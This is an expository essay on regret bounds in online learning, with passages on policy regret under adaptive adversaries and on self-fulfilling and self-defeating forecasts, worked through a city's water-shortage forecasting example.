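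The limit on the size of losses matters more in practice. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) shows that when losses are occasionally enormous, as in financial markets, regret may have to grow faster than √T, and in one case it grows as T to the power 2/3. Squared loss on a probability can't exceed 1, so the city avoids this difficulty as long as it scores forecasts. It might face the difficulty if it scored its forecasters by the money it lost, and one drought in a century caused most of those losses.

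### What the event may depend on

Every step of the proof holds whether or not the event happens in that round, so the bound holds whatever caused the event, even if the learner's forecast was among the causes. If the newspaper printed the learner's forecast in the morning and its readers caused a shortage by filling their bathtubs, the bound would still hold. Shibukawa and Ito let the losses take any values after the learner has set its weights for the round, and Harvey and colleagues let the losses depend on those weights.

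It also doesn't matter whether someone fixes all the events in advance or chooses each one in response to the forecasts so far. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that the two are equivalent when the learner uses no randomness, because anyone who knows the learner's rule can work out in advance what it will do.

Sometimes the learner cannot average the forecasts. Suppose the city must announce either "shortage" or "no shortage" and has a loss of 1 each time it is wrong. For any deterministic rule, some sequence of events makes the rule wrong in all T rounds. If one forecaster always predicts a shortage and another always predicts no shortage, one of them is right in at least half the rounds. The rule's external regret is then at least T/2, so no bound that grows like √T is possible.

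The usual solution is to pick one forecaster at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential weights. The learner's expected loss is then exactly the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, so the same proof bounds the expected regret by √((T/2) ln N). The actual regret can be higher through bad luck. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with two forecasters and 100 rounds, the actual regret is at most about 18 with at least 95% probability.

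This version does need the event to be independent of the learner's current pick, though the event may depend on the weights and on all the learner's past picks. If the event always contradicts the forecaster the learner has just picked, the learner is wrong 100 times in 100 rounds. The better of the two forecasters is wrong at most 50 times, so the regret is at least 50.

| What the event may depend on | Averaged forecast, convex loss | One forecaster picked at random |
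|---|---|---|
| The learner's rule only | Bound holds | Bound holds |
| Past forecasts or picks as well | Bound holds | Bound holds |
| The current forecast or pick as well | Bound holds | Bound can fail |

The guarantee still holds when events depend on past picks, because the weights depend only on the forecasters' losses. Someone who has seen every earlier pick still knows only the probabilities of the next one. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses the same reasoning to extend a guarantee from events fixed in advance to events that depend on the learner's past behaviour.

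There are some exceptions. Some methods add random noise to the forecasters' records and follow whoever then looks best. According to *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, if the learner draws the noise only once, an opponent who sees its past decisions can eventually work out the noise and cause large losses. Drawing new noise in every round prevents this. The argument also fails if the learner sees only the losses of the forecasters it picks, because its weights then depend on its past picks. Harvey and colleagues add that an opponent who sees past picks and decides when the game ends can force slightly more regret than √T by stopping after the learner has a run of bad luck.

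### The records of A and B

In the water example, the forecasters' expected squared losses depend on whether the city restricts water use.

| Year | Chance of a shortage | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Unrestricted | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The city restricts when it follows A but not when it follows B, so whichever forecaster it follows looks worse.

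Suppose first that the city picks one forecaster each year and acts on that forecast alone. The theorem for random picks assumes that the event doesn't depend on the current pick, but here it does. In a year when the city follows A, its expected loss is 0.34, while the average for the two forecasters is 0.215. In a year when it follows B, its expected loss is 0.49 and the average is 0.365. In both cases the city does worse than the average by 0.125. The better forecaster over the whole period does at least as well as the average of the two, so the city's expected external regret over 100 years is at least 12.5, more than twice the bound. The yearly gap is 0.125 for any method of picking, so it doesn't help to pick at random or to follow the forecaster with the best record so far.

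Herrmann points out that these bounds cover the worst possible sequence of events, and expects real forecasting to go better because the world is not an adversary. That is reasonable for weather. In the water example, though, the city's regret grows in proportion to the number of years even though nobody wants its forecasts to fail, because its own response to the shortage forecasts tends to make them wrong.

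Suppose the city uses the exponentially weighted average and restricts whenever the average is above 1/3, the threshold from the original cost table. In the first year the average is 0.35, so the city restricts. If there is no shortage, the average falls to 0.340 and the city restricts again. After a second year without a shortage, the average is 0.329 and the city stops restricting. A shortage is then likely in the third year, which would bring the average back to 0.349 and restore the restrictions.

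Each year of restriction raises A's expected total loss by 0.25 relative to B's and lowers the average, while a year without restriction does the reverse. The average therefore stays close to 1/3, and in the long run the city restricts in half the years. Shortages occur in about 35% of years.

Over time, A and B each have an expected loss of about 0.29 a year, which is the average of 0.34 and 0.24 for A and of 0.09 and 0.49 for B. A forecast of 1/3 has an expected loss of 0.14 in restricted years and 0.31 in unrestricted ones, which averages about 0.23. The learner's expected loss is therefore about 0.06 a year lower than either forecaster's, and its external regret after 100 years is around −6. The theorem guarantees only that this regret will not exceed 5.9.

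Almost all of the advantage comes from convexity. When two forecasts differ by 0.5 and have roughly equal weight, the squared loss of their average is about 0.06 less than the average of their squared losses, whether or not there is a shortage. The learner gains nothing here from finding out who knows more about reservoirs. The two records are practically tied, although following A every year would lead to the better policy.

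### One probability for two acts

Herrmann recommends these methods to policy makers but explains that they may not be enough, because they provide "unconditional probabilities, not suppositional probabilities". The unconditional probability of a shortage is how likely one is overall, allowing for whatever the city may do. The suppositional probability is how likely one would be if the city chose a particular act. The two are the same if act-state independence holds, but otherwise the city needs the suppositional ones. Herrmann thinks it is unclear how or whether the methods can help in that case, though he suggests asking every forecaster for one forecast per act.

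The water example supports his argument. The learner's forecasts are close to 0.35, the overall rate of shortages, and no other constant forecast would have a lower expected loss. But the chance of a shortage in any given year is either 0.1 or 0.6, never 0.35. The overall rate is an average of those two figures that depends on how often the city happened to restrict.

Herrmann allows that approximate independence may be good enough, but how close it must be depends on the costs. Suppose the city trusts B and does not restrict, when restricting would have an expected cost of 2.4. If lifting restrictions raised the chance of a shortage from 0.1 to 0.2, the true expected cost of not restricting would be 2, and the decision would still be right. The decision becomes wrong once the increase exceeds 0.14, and in the example the increase is 0.5.

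Act-state dependence also weakens one of Herrmann's practical arguments for the method. He expects rival political groups to accept it because each believes that its own experts will predict well and so gain influence over policy. In the water example, a forecaster who gains enough influence to decide what the city does can expect her record to get worse. A group that understood this might prefer its forecaster to build a good record while the city followed somebody else.

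The bound leaves out two things the city needs to know. The first is how each forecaster would have done if the city had always followed her. A's 0.29 comes from both restricted and unrestricted years, but a city that always followed A would have had only restricted years. External regret does not account for this difference, but policy regret does, because it uses the events that would have occurred if the learner had always followed that forecaster.

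The other question is whether the city chose well. In the version of the example where not restricting dominates, a city that uses one probability for both acts never restricts. The chance of a shortage is then 0.6 every year, and A's expected loss is 0.24 against B's 0.49. After 100 years, B would typically have about 0.3% of the weight, and the learner's forecast would be almost exactly 0.6, which is correct. The bound on external regret holds throughout, yet the city has taken the worse act every year, at an expected cost of 6 instead of 3. The city could not discover the mistake from its records, because they contain no year in which it restricted.

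## What would have happened under another forecaster

Suppose the council looks back on a long period in which it followed the averaged forecast and restricted water use in about half the years. Shortages occurred in 35% of years. The city paid 4.2 a year on average, halfway between the 2.4 it pays with restriction and the 6 without. The council wants to know whether it should have followed A or B throughout.

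A city that always restricted would have had shortages in 10% of years, and a city that never did would have had them in 60%. Adding up each policy's cost from the record misses this difference because it uses the record's 35% shortage rate for both. Restricting costs 2, plus 4 more in a shortage, so always taking A's advice appears to cost 2 + 4 × 0.35 = 3.4 a year. Not restricting costs 10 in a shortage, so always taking B's advice appears to cost 10 × 0.35 = 3.5.

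| Policy | Yearly cost with the shortages on record | Yearly cost with the shortages the policy would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow A and restrict | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Always follow B and do not restrict | 3.5 | 6 |
| What the city did | 4.2 | 4.2 |

External regret compares the city with the best policy in the first column of costs, and comes to 0.8 a year. Policy regret uses the second column and comes to 1.8. The choice of column matters even more for comparing the forecasters, since A beats B by 0.1 a year in the first and by 3.6 in the second. (The guarantee for averaged forecasts does not apply to the 0.8, which is measured in costs.)

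### What each definition holds fixed

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave policy regret its name and its usual definition. Write x₁, x₂, … for the learner's choices, and let the loss in round t, fₜ, depend on every choice so far. Then

policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

The second sum is the total loss of someone who chose y from the first round onwards. If the learner chooses at random, the first sum is an expected value. For external regret, they write

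external regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

Here only the present choice changes and the past stays fixed. They point out that this is a peculiar situation, in which the environment reacts to what the learner actually did while the learner secretly does y in every round.

Their formula for external regret does not quite match the council's calculation. The function fₜ already includes the effect of this year's act on this year's shortage, so it gives an expected cost of 2.4 for restricting and 6 for not restricting. In the water example both formulas therefore give 1.8. The council got 0.8 because it calculated the cost of the act it had not taken by assuming the shortages would have been the same.

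If an act affects only the current year, the city can avoid this mistake by learning from the costs it has actually paid and leaving the other act's cost blank. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine she played. Exp3, a version of exponential weights for bandit feedback, has an expected regret of at most √(7Tk ln k) over T rounds, with k choices and losses between 0 and 1. For the city, that is at most about 3.1 a year over 100 years and 0.31 a year over 10,000. A council that tossed a coin every year would have a regret of 1.8 a year, so the bound doesn't show that Exp3 does better than a coin over the first century, but in the long run Exp3 will learn to follow A.

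Policy regret also depends on which loss is used to calculate it. Suppose a third forecaster always gives 0.3. The city does not restrict when it follows her, so shortages come in 60% of years and her expected squared loss is 0.33. She would be more accurate than A, whose expected squared loss is 0.34 when the city always follows A. But following her costs the city 6 a year, while following A costs 2.4, so the city should calculate its policy regret from costs.

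### When restriction takes a year to work

The two formulas give different answers when an act affects later years. Suppose restriction fills the reservoir for the following year, so the chance of a shortage is 0.1 if the city restricted last year and 0.6 if it did not. The expected costs are as follows.

| Last year | Restrict this year | Do not restrict this year |
|---|---|---|
| City restricted | 2.4 | 1 |
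| City did not restrict | 4.4 | 6 |

A city that always restricts loses 2.4 a year, compared with an average of 2.7 for alternating and 6 for never restricting. No other policy does better in the long run, so the city has no policy regret. But its external regret grows by 1.4 every year, because the reservoir is already full and lifting the restrictions for that year alone would have reduced the loss by 1.4. To lower its external regret, the city would have to restrict less often. If it chose its acts by exponential weights, it would settle near a shortage rate of 1/3, where the two acts look equally good, and lose about 3.3 a year.

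No policy keeps both kinds of regret low in this example. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that such conflicts can occur, using a game with rewards instead of losses. A player gets ½ for repeating her choice from the previous two rounds, 1 for switching after two identical choices, and 0 if her previous two choices differed. If she never switches, she gets ½ per round, but switching in any given round would have earned 1, so her external regret grows by ½ per round. Their example needs a small correction, because a player who repeats left, left, right, right also averages ½ and has no external regret. Lowering the reward for switching from 1 to 0.9 removes this exception.

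They also show that the conflict disappears when two players both use low-external-regret methods that respond only slightly to the last few rounds, as exponential weights does. This offers limited reassurance because their measure of policy regret counts only the opponent's reaction to the player's last m choices, and such an opponent hardly reacts to those. The opponent might have responded quite differently if the player had behaved differently for a thousand rounds.

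### Choices that cannot be undone

No method can guarantee low policy regret if the environment may react to all of the learner's past choices. Arora and colleagues (2012) prove this with a short example. Suppose the learner chooses y in the first round with probability p, and the loss in that round is 0 whatever the choice. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the first choice was y and 0 if it was not, regardless of what the learner does after the first round.

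The learner's expected total loss is about pT. Sticking to a different choice from the start would have led to no loss, so the policy regret is also about pT. With two choices, the learner must pick one of them with probability at least ½ in the first round, so for every method there is an environment in which policy regret grows by at least about ½ per round. External regret is zero throughout, because all choices have the same loss after the first round.

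A city would be in this position if a single year of unrestricted pumping permanently contaminated its aquifer with seawater. The city could avoid the damage if it knew of the danger, but the theorem is about learners who start without such knowledge. For all they know, restricting pumping might be what causes permanent harm.

Policy regret can also grow in proportion to T without any single fatal mistake. This happens if the environment sets each choice's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 currently gives it. Exp3 ends up dividing its probability evenly, so with two choices it loses ½ per round. A forecaster that always made the same choice would have had an average loss approaching zero.

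A method can even achieve low external regret by doing badly. Suppose that after a certain choice, every option has a loss of 1 in the next round. A method that always made that choice would have almost no external regret, since no other option would have done better after the first round. Arora and colleagues write that such a method is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

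The impossibility proof requires an environment whose reaction never fades. Arora and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the loss in each round depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. They call such an environment memory-bounded. The city whose restrictions take a year to work has m = 1.

Their remedy is to switch choices less often. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, a standard method such as Exp3 makes a choice, and the learner keeps to it until the block ends. The method then receives the average loss for the block, as if a single round had passed. After the first m rounds of a block, the environment is reacting only to the current choice, so the learner's losses are the same as if it had made that choice from the beginning.

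Suppose the city uses blocks of five years. A restricted block that follows an unrestricted one costs 4.4 in the first year and 2.4 in each of the other four, an average of 2.8 a year. An unrestricted block that follows a restricted one costs 1 in the first year and 6 in each of the other four, an average of 5 a year. Lifting restrictions therefore appears to cost less than keeping them if the city judges by the first year, but much more if it judges by all five.

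If the standard method has an external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the method with blocks satisfies

policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + m · T/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret of the standard method, which makes T/τ choices that each last for a block of τ rounds. The second accounts for the first m rounds of every block, when the environment may still be reacting to earlier choices, and each of those rounds can add at most 1 to the regret. The third covers any rounds left over at the end.

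For Exp3, R(J) is a constant times √J, so the first term grows as √(Tτ). Longer blocks make this term larger and the second one smaller. The best compromise is a block length proportional to T^(1/3), which makes both terms grow as T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Regret per round still approaches zero, but more slowly than external regret per round can.

For decisions that a city makes once a year, the guarantee is very weak. With two choices and m = 1, its main term is about 4.3 × T^(2/3), which over 100 years is 92 out of a worst possible total of 100. The bound on yearly regret would take about 1,700 years to fall below the difference between always restricting and never restricting. A system that made a similar choice every hour would reach that point in ten weeks. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a city with steadier conditions could learn faster.

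Others had worked on the problem before 2012. According to Arora and colleagues, Merhav and co-authors reached the T^(2/3) rate in 2002 for learners who see the loss of every choice. In 2006 de Farias and Megiddo published a family of methods for combining expert advice in reactive environments. They did not measure regret in the usual way, which makes their results hard to compare with later ones. They also assumed that, from any point, the learner can find out the value of sticking to any choice by repeating it for long enough. The impossibility example breaks this assumption, because after the wrong first choice the learner can repeat the better one forever and see no improvement.

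### Why the rate is slower

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that no method can improve much on T^(2/3) in several of these settings. It left open the case where the learner sees every choice's loss and the environment has a memory of one round. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) settled that case. The table gives the best achievable growth of policy regret, leaving out logarithmic factors.

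| What the loss depends on | Learner sees the loss of every choice | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| The present choice | √T | √T |
| The present choice, plus a charge for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| The present choice and the one before | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| The present choice and the last m | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Every choice so far | T | T |

The case where each switch adds 1 to the learner's loss shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider two choices whose losses move up and down together at random over T rounds, with one choice's loss always T^(−1/3) lower. A learner who stays with one choice sees only the random movement, so it cannot tell whether it has the better one. Finding out takes about T^(2/3) switches, which add about T^(2/3) to its loss. A learner who never finds out loses about an extra T^(−1/3) per round, which also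 totals about T^(2/3).

A learner who can see both losses notices the difference between them without switching, so its regret grows only as √T. It loses this advantage if this year's loss depends entirely on last year's choice, because all of this year's choices then have the same loss, and it learns no more from seeing every choice's loss than from seeing one.

The argument about switching charges assumes that losses drift over time. If losses are instead independent draws from the same distribution, a learner that faces a switching charge and sees only its own losses can bring its regret back to roughly √T with very few switches. So it matters to the city whether dry years come at random or in long runs. If they come in runs, a decade with restrictions and a decade without may differ mainly in the weather.

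### Fixed rules, fading memories and small reactions

More recently, in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) assumes instead that the opponent has one fixed rule for reacting to the learner's last m policies. Under this assumption, the learner can bring policy regret back down to about √T. In a partially observable Markov game, a hidden state changes in response to what both sides do, and each side sees only signs of it. The city, for example, can read the reservoir gauge but cannot see how much water residents have stored.

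The learner in this method keeps a set of models of both the world and the opponent that fit the data so far. It adopts the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models and keeps it for an epoch. It discards the first m − 1 episodes of each epoch, while the opponent is still adjusting. The maximum length of an epoch doubles each time, which keeps changes of policy rare. The learner also ends an epoch early if the data contradict the model behind its policy, since it could otherwise keep a bad policy for a number of episodes proportional to T. Arora proves that no method can beat √T here, even against an opponent who never reacts. The result depends on the opponent reacting smoothly to changes of policy and on the true model being among those the learner considers.

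Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that bounded memory is too restrictive when the environment consists of other players. A move in the first round can change an opponent's next move, which changes later moves, so the effects can continue after the players have forgotten the first move. They propose Repeated Policy Regret, a measure that compares the learner with strategies that can respond to the other players.

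They illustrate the difference with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two players who minimise external regret end up always defecting and get 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, they get 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat has high external regret because defecting would score higher in every round if the other player's moves stayed the same. It has low Repeated Policy Regret because the other player would soon respond to defection by defecting.

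Liu and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee low Repeated Policy Regret unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponents' strategies have imperfect recall. Limiting recall to the last m rounds may not be enough, because players can encode earlier events in their recent moves. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of older rounds fades exponentially. If that influence halves with each round, the probability of any move differs by at most about 0.1% between two histories that share their last nine rounds.

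Another approach limits the size of the reaction but not its memory. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) assumes that the expected loss of a choice in round t differs by at most εₜ between any two histories. Over any run of n rounds, the εₜ may sum to at most a constant times √n. With a constant of 1, the average reaction over 10,000 rounds can be at most 0.01. The paper proves its bounds for external regret, but policy regret can exceed external regret by at most the sum of the εₜ, so a √T bound on external regret also gives a √T bound on policy regret.

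As they note, neither kind of limit implies the other. The city whose restrictions take a year to work has a memory of only one year, but last year's act changes the expected cost of not restricting from 1 to 6. This difference is half the full scale and recurs every year, so it is far too large for their assumption. An effect that lasted forever but shrank quickly enough would satisfy their assumption and violate any bound on memory.

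### Testing a counterfactual

Some people may distrust policy regret because nobody observes the history it refers to. The city has no record of a century in which it always followed A. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* points out that a learner combining experts in a reactive environment faces a further difficulty. Even if it knows that an expert acting alone would have had no loss, it still needs to know how that expert would do from the learner's own position. For example, the city may already have drained its reservoir by the time it considers following A.

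But external regret also rests on a counterfactual. The figure of 3.4 a year for always following A isn't in the city's accounts. The council calculated it by falsely assuming that the shortages would have come in the same years. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) makes the same criticism of external regret where the other side adapts strategically.

One of Okumura's examples is an advertiser who uses Exp3 to decide whether to bid high or low for advertising space. Suppose each advert is worth either 0.2 or 0.4 to the advertiser, and the platform does not know which. The platform charges 0.3 for a while. Only an advertiser with the higher value learns to bid high at that price, so the platform can infer the value from the bids and then charge just below it. Bidding high is still the best choice at the new prices, so the advertiser's external regret stays low even though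 it loses nearly all its profit.

The better reply to the objection is that the counterfactual can be tested if the reaction is bounded. If the chance of a shortage depends only on this year's and last year's acts, it is the same in the second year of a run of restriction as in the hundredth. A city that restricts for five years and then stops for five gets at least four years of relevant evidence about each policy. Arora's 2026 method relies on the same fact when it discards the first episodes of an epoch.

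Okumura also has the advertiser test whether the platform reacts. Whatever an advert is worth to it, the advertiser first tries every action equally often and then settles on the best. If the later prices or results for that action differ from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain, the advertiser stops trading for good. This threat gives the platform a reason to keep its terms steady.

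The reply is convincing where the bound is known, but data alone cannot establish the bound. In the impossibility example, every round after the first looks the same, and no later experiment could show that a different first choice would have been better. Similarly, a record in which reactions seem to fade within a year cannot rule out a reaction that takes thirty years. The city needs outside knowledge, such as an engineer's estimate of how long the reservoir takes to refill. If the reservoir depends on groundwater that takes decades to recover, the blocks would have to be so long that the city could hardly make any comparisons.

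The forecasts may also depend on which forecaster the city follows. A and B never change their forecasts, so the city knows what they would have said in any history. A real forecaster learns from the shortages she sees, and she would have seen different ones if the city had always followed her. Following her for a block of years would also show how her forecasts change, provided she relies mainly on recent years.

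## When a forecast can be correct about an event it changes

Whichever of A and B the city follows is wrong that year. A more skilful forecaster might do better by allowing for the effect of her own forecast, but whether she can depends on how people react to it.

Write R(f) for the probability of a shortage once the forecast f has gone out. R is the reaction function. A forecast is correct if it equals the probability that results from issuing it:

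R(f) = f.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R. On a graph of the resulting probability against the forecast, the fixed points lie where the curve for R meets the 45° diagonal.

Suppose the city leaves water use to its households, who save more water the more worried they are, so that

R(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f.

If the forecaster announces 0.6, the households save enough to lower the chance to 0.3, so she is wrong. If she announces 0.1, they save little and the chance is 0.55, so she is wrong again. If she announces 0.4, the chance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so she is right, and no other announcement would have been correct. If she had kept her forecast private, the correct number would have been 0.6.

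### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating reactions

The households' reaction is self-defeating, because a higher forecast makes a shortage less likely. A reaction is self-fulfilling if a higher forecast makes the event more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) treats both as cases of performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes medical examples of each. A hospital that expects a discharged patient to return within weeks may arrange extra follow-up care, which keeps the patient at home. A prediction that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

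The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Philosophers who took up the idea usually asked whether announcing a prediction turned it from false to true. In 2011 Kopec pointed out that this test excludes any event that depends even slightly on chance, and proposed asking instead whether the announcement changes the event's probability.

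Lowe (2018) argues in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* that this is still too narrow. In a series of experiments from 1981, most groups gave between 40% and 60% of their resources to a shared fund, while economics graduate students gave about 20%. Economic theory, in its strong form, predicts that nobody gives anything. If hearing this prediction lowers people's contributions from 50% to 20%, the theory has made people behave more as it describes, even though the prediction is still false and a total of exactly zero is hardly more likely than before. A reaction function avoids this problem because R can stand for an average contribution or a price as well as a probability.

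Whether people's reaction to a forecast fulfils it often depends on how they respond to each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and they make a forecast of a traffic jam wrong. Depositors who withdraw their money because they expect others to do so are trackers, and they make a forecast of a bank run come true.

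Households that fill their bathtubs because they expect their neighbours to do so are trackers too. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 0.1 for any forecast up to 0.3, because nobody is alarmed, and 0.9 for any forecast from 0.7 upwards, because everybody hoards. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance rises in a straight line. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are then all correct, because each matches the chance of a shortage that it produces, but they have very different consequences for the city. If a shortage means a loss of 10, as before, the city's expected loss is 1 a year under the lowest forecast and 9 under the highest.

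### The 1954 theorems

Merton's work raised the question of whether social scientists could ever make correct public predictions. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that they could. Herbert Simon argued the same in a separate paper that year, applying the argument to published election forecasts. Harel (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. If the quantity being forecast must lie between two finite limits, and the reaction function is continuous (it has no jumps), then at least one correct forecast exists.

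The proof relies on a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer about continuous functions, but a simpler argument is enough for a single probability. R(0) can't be below 0, so the curve is on or above the diagonal at the left edge of the graph. R(1) can't be above 1, so the curve is on or below the diagonal at the right edge. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities, such as the prices of several crops.

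Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a correct private forecast was possible, and argued that a forecaster who can make one must already understand how people form expectations and act on them. She therefore knows R and can solve for the fixed point. They concluded that making a forecast public adds no special difficulty.

Knowing R is hard, though. Palacio-Vera points out that it includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the households in the first example pay attention, the chance of a shortage is 0.6 − 0.25f and the correct forecast is 0.48. A forecaster who thinks they all pay attention will announce 0.4, and the chance will be 0.5. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster who doesn't know R may have no way to find it.

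In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. When enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe her. When nearly all are trackers, whether she can be correct depends on her credibility. If everyone believes her, she can be right in public where no correct private forecast was possible, because her announcement settles which outcome everyone will expect. This helps somewhat if she addresses the same audience every year, but not if she makes a single announcement, because nobody has had time to learn from a mistake.

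### Reactions that jump

The theorem does not apply to the original water example, because the chance of a shortage drops from 0.6 to 0.1 once the forecast exceeds 1/3 and the city restricts use. A correct forecast would have to be 0.6 or 0.1, but forecasting 0.6 makes the chance 0.1, and forecasting 0.1 makes it 0.6, so no forecast is correct. The forecaster does best by forecasting slightly more than 1/3, which is wrong by about 0.23.

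Jumps like this are common, because people often act only when a forecast passes some cut-off. Critics of the 1954 theorems give other reasons why reactions may not be continuous, and Harel reviews several. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be a multiple of 10%, so a forecast of 25% cannot be correct. Newspapers round their figures, and readers round them again. Shoppers treat $40 as a different kind of price from $39.99.

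The objection about small electorates applies to forecasts of vote shares but not to forecasts of probabilities, since a candidate's chance of winning can be any number from 0 to 1. Rounding can rule out an exactly correct forecast and still leave one that is close. Suppose the water-saving households round every forecast to the nearest 0.25. No forecast is then exactly correct, but a forecast of 0.375 is off by only 0.025. The households round it up to 0.5, and the chance of the event becomes 0.35.

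The direction of the jump matters as well as its size. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and only a downward jump can take it from above to below without touching the diagonal. If doctors withdraw treatment once the predicted risk of death passes a cut-off, the risk jumps upwards, and at least one correct forecast still exists provided there are no downward jumps elsewhere. If schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, the chance jumps downwards there. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the chance of graduating is much higher just below the cut-off than just above it. A pupil whose chance would be 0.6 without help and 0.9 with it has no correct forecast if the cut-off is 0.7.

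Harel adds two kinds of reaction that he thinks make correct forecasts impossible. In one, people react in ways that nobody could have predicted, as when an engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit the Earth invents a way to deflect it. He accepts that inventions also make forecasts wrong when nobody reacts to them, though a warning may prompt an invention that would not otherwise have happened. But "impossible" seems too strong for probability forecasts. A forecaster who can't tell what the engineer will invent can still give a probability that he will succeed, and that probability could be correct.

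The other kind is deliberate sabotage. Grunberg and Modigliani compared a public forecast to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show her coin first. If whoever controls the outcome wants the forecast to fail, it will. They thought such cases unimportant in practice, but Harel disagrees. He suggests that wheat growers under a price cap might produce less than the government's economist predicted, at some cost to themselves, to create a shortage that discredits her and gets the cap raised. He admits that such cases would be hard to verify, because firms would hide what they were doing. In the water example, the forecast fails just as surely, although the city only wants to keep its costs down.

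### Refitting to past outcomes

Forecasters who don't know the reaction function usually learn from results. They issue a forecast, see how often the event happens, and change the forecast to match. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named this repeated risk minimisation in the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction to machine learning. If a forecaster keeps each forecast long enough to see the true rate of shortages, her next forecast is R applied to the last one, so she is in effect searching for a fixed point of R.

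With the water-saving households, a forecaster who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.3, then 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125. Each step halves her distance from 0.4. The other two reactions give different results.

| Who reacts | Correct forecasts | What refitting does |
|---|---|---|
| Households that save water when warned | 0.4 | Approaches 0.4 from any start |
| Households that hoard when warned | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Goes to 0.1 from below 0.5, and to 0.9 from above |
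| A city that restricts use above 1/3 | None | Alternates between 0.6 and 0.1 |

In the second case, a forecaster who starts at 0.45 moves to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, while one who starts at 0.55 moves to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Both end up with excellent records, but neither could tell from her own that the other's forecast would also have come true.

Perdomo and his co-authors proved that refitting converges if the reaction is weak enough, and their result covers models with any number of adjustable values, or parameters. Three quantities matter:

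- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit.
- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

Each refit multiplies the distance to the solution by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, the process converges to a single solution. For a single probability and squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the ratio is the steepest slope of the reaction function, which is 0.5 for the water-saving households.

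The limit of 1 is sharp. If the chance of a shortage were 0.8 − f, the forecast 0.4 would still be correct, but refitting from 0.6 would give 0.2, then 0.6 again, and so on forever. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. Refitting can still converge in such cases. The hoarding households' reaction has a slope of 2 in the middle, yet refitting settles down, though where it settles depends on the starting forecast.

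Refitting to data from earlier rounds, as well as the latest one, can help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this converges for a broader class of problems than using the latest round alone, and in their experiments it was also faster. For example, if a forecast of f leads to a shortage rate of 0.8 − f, then after forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2 the forecaster has seen rates of 0.2 and 0.6. Her next forecast, if she averages them, is 0.4, which is correct, so she stays there.

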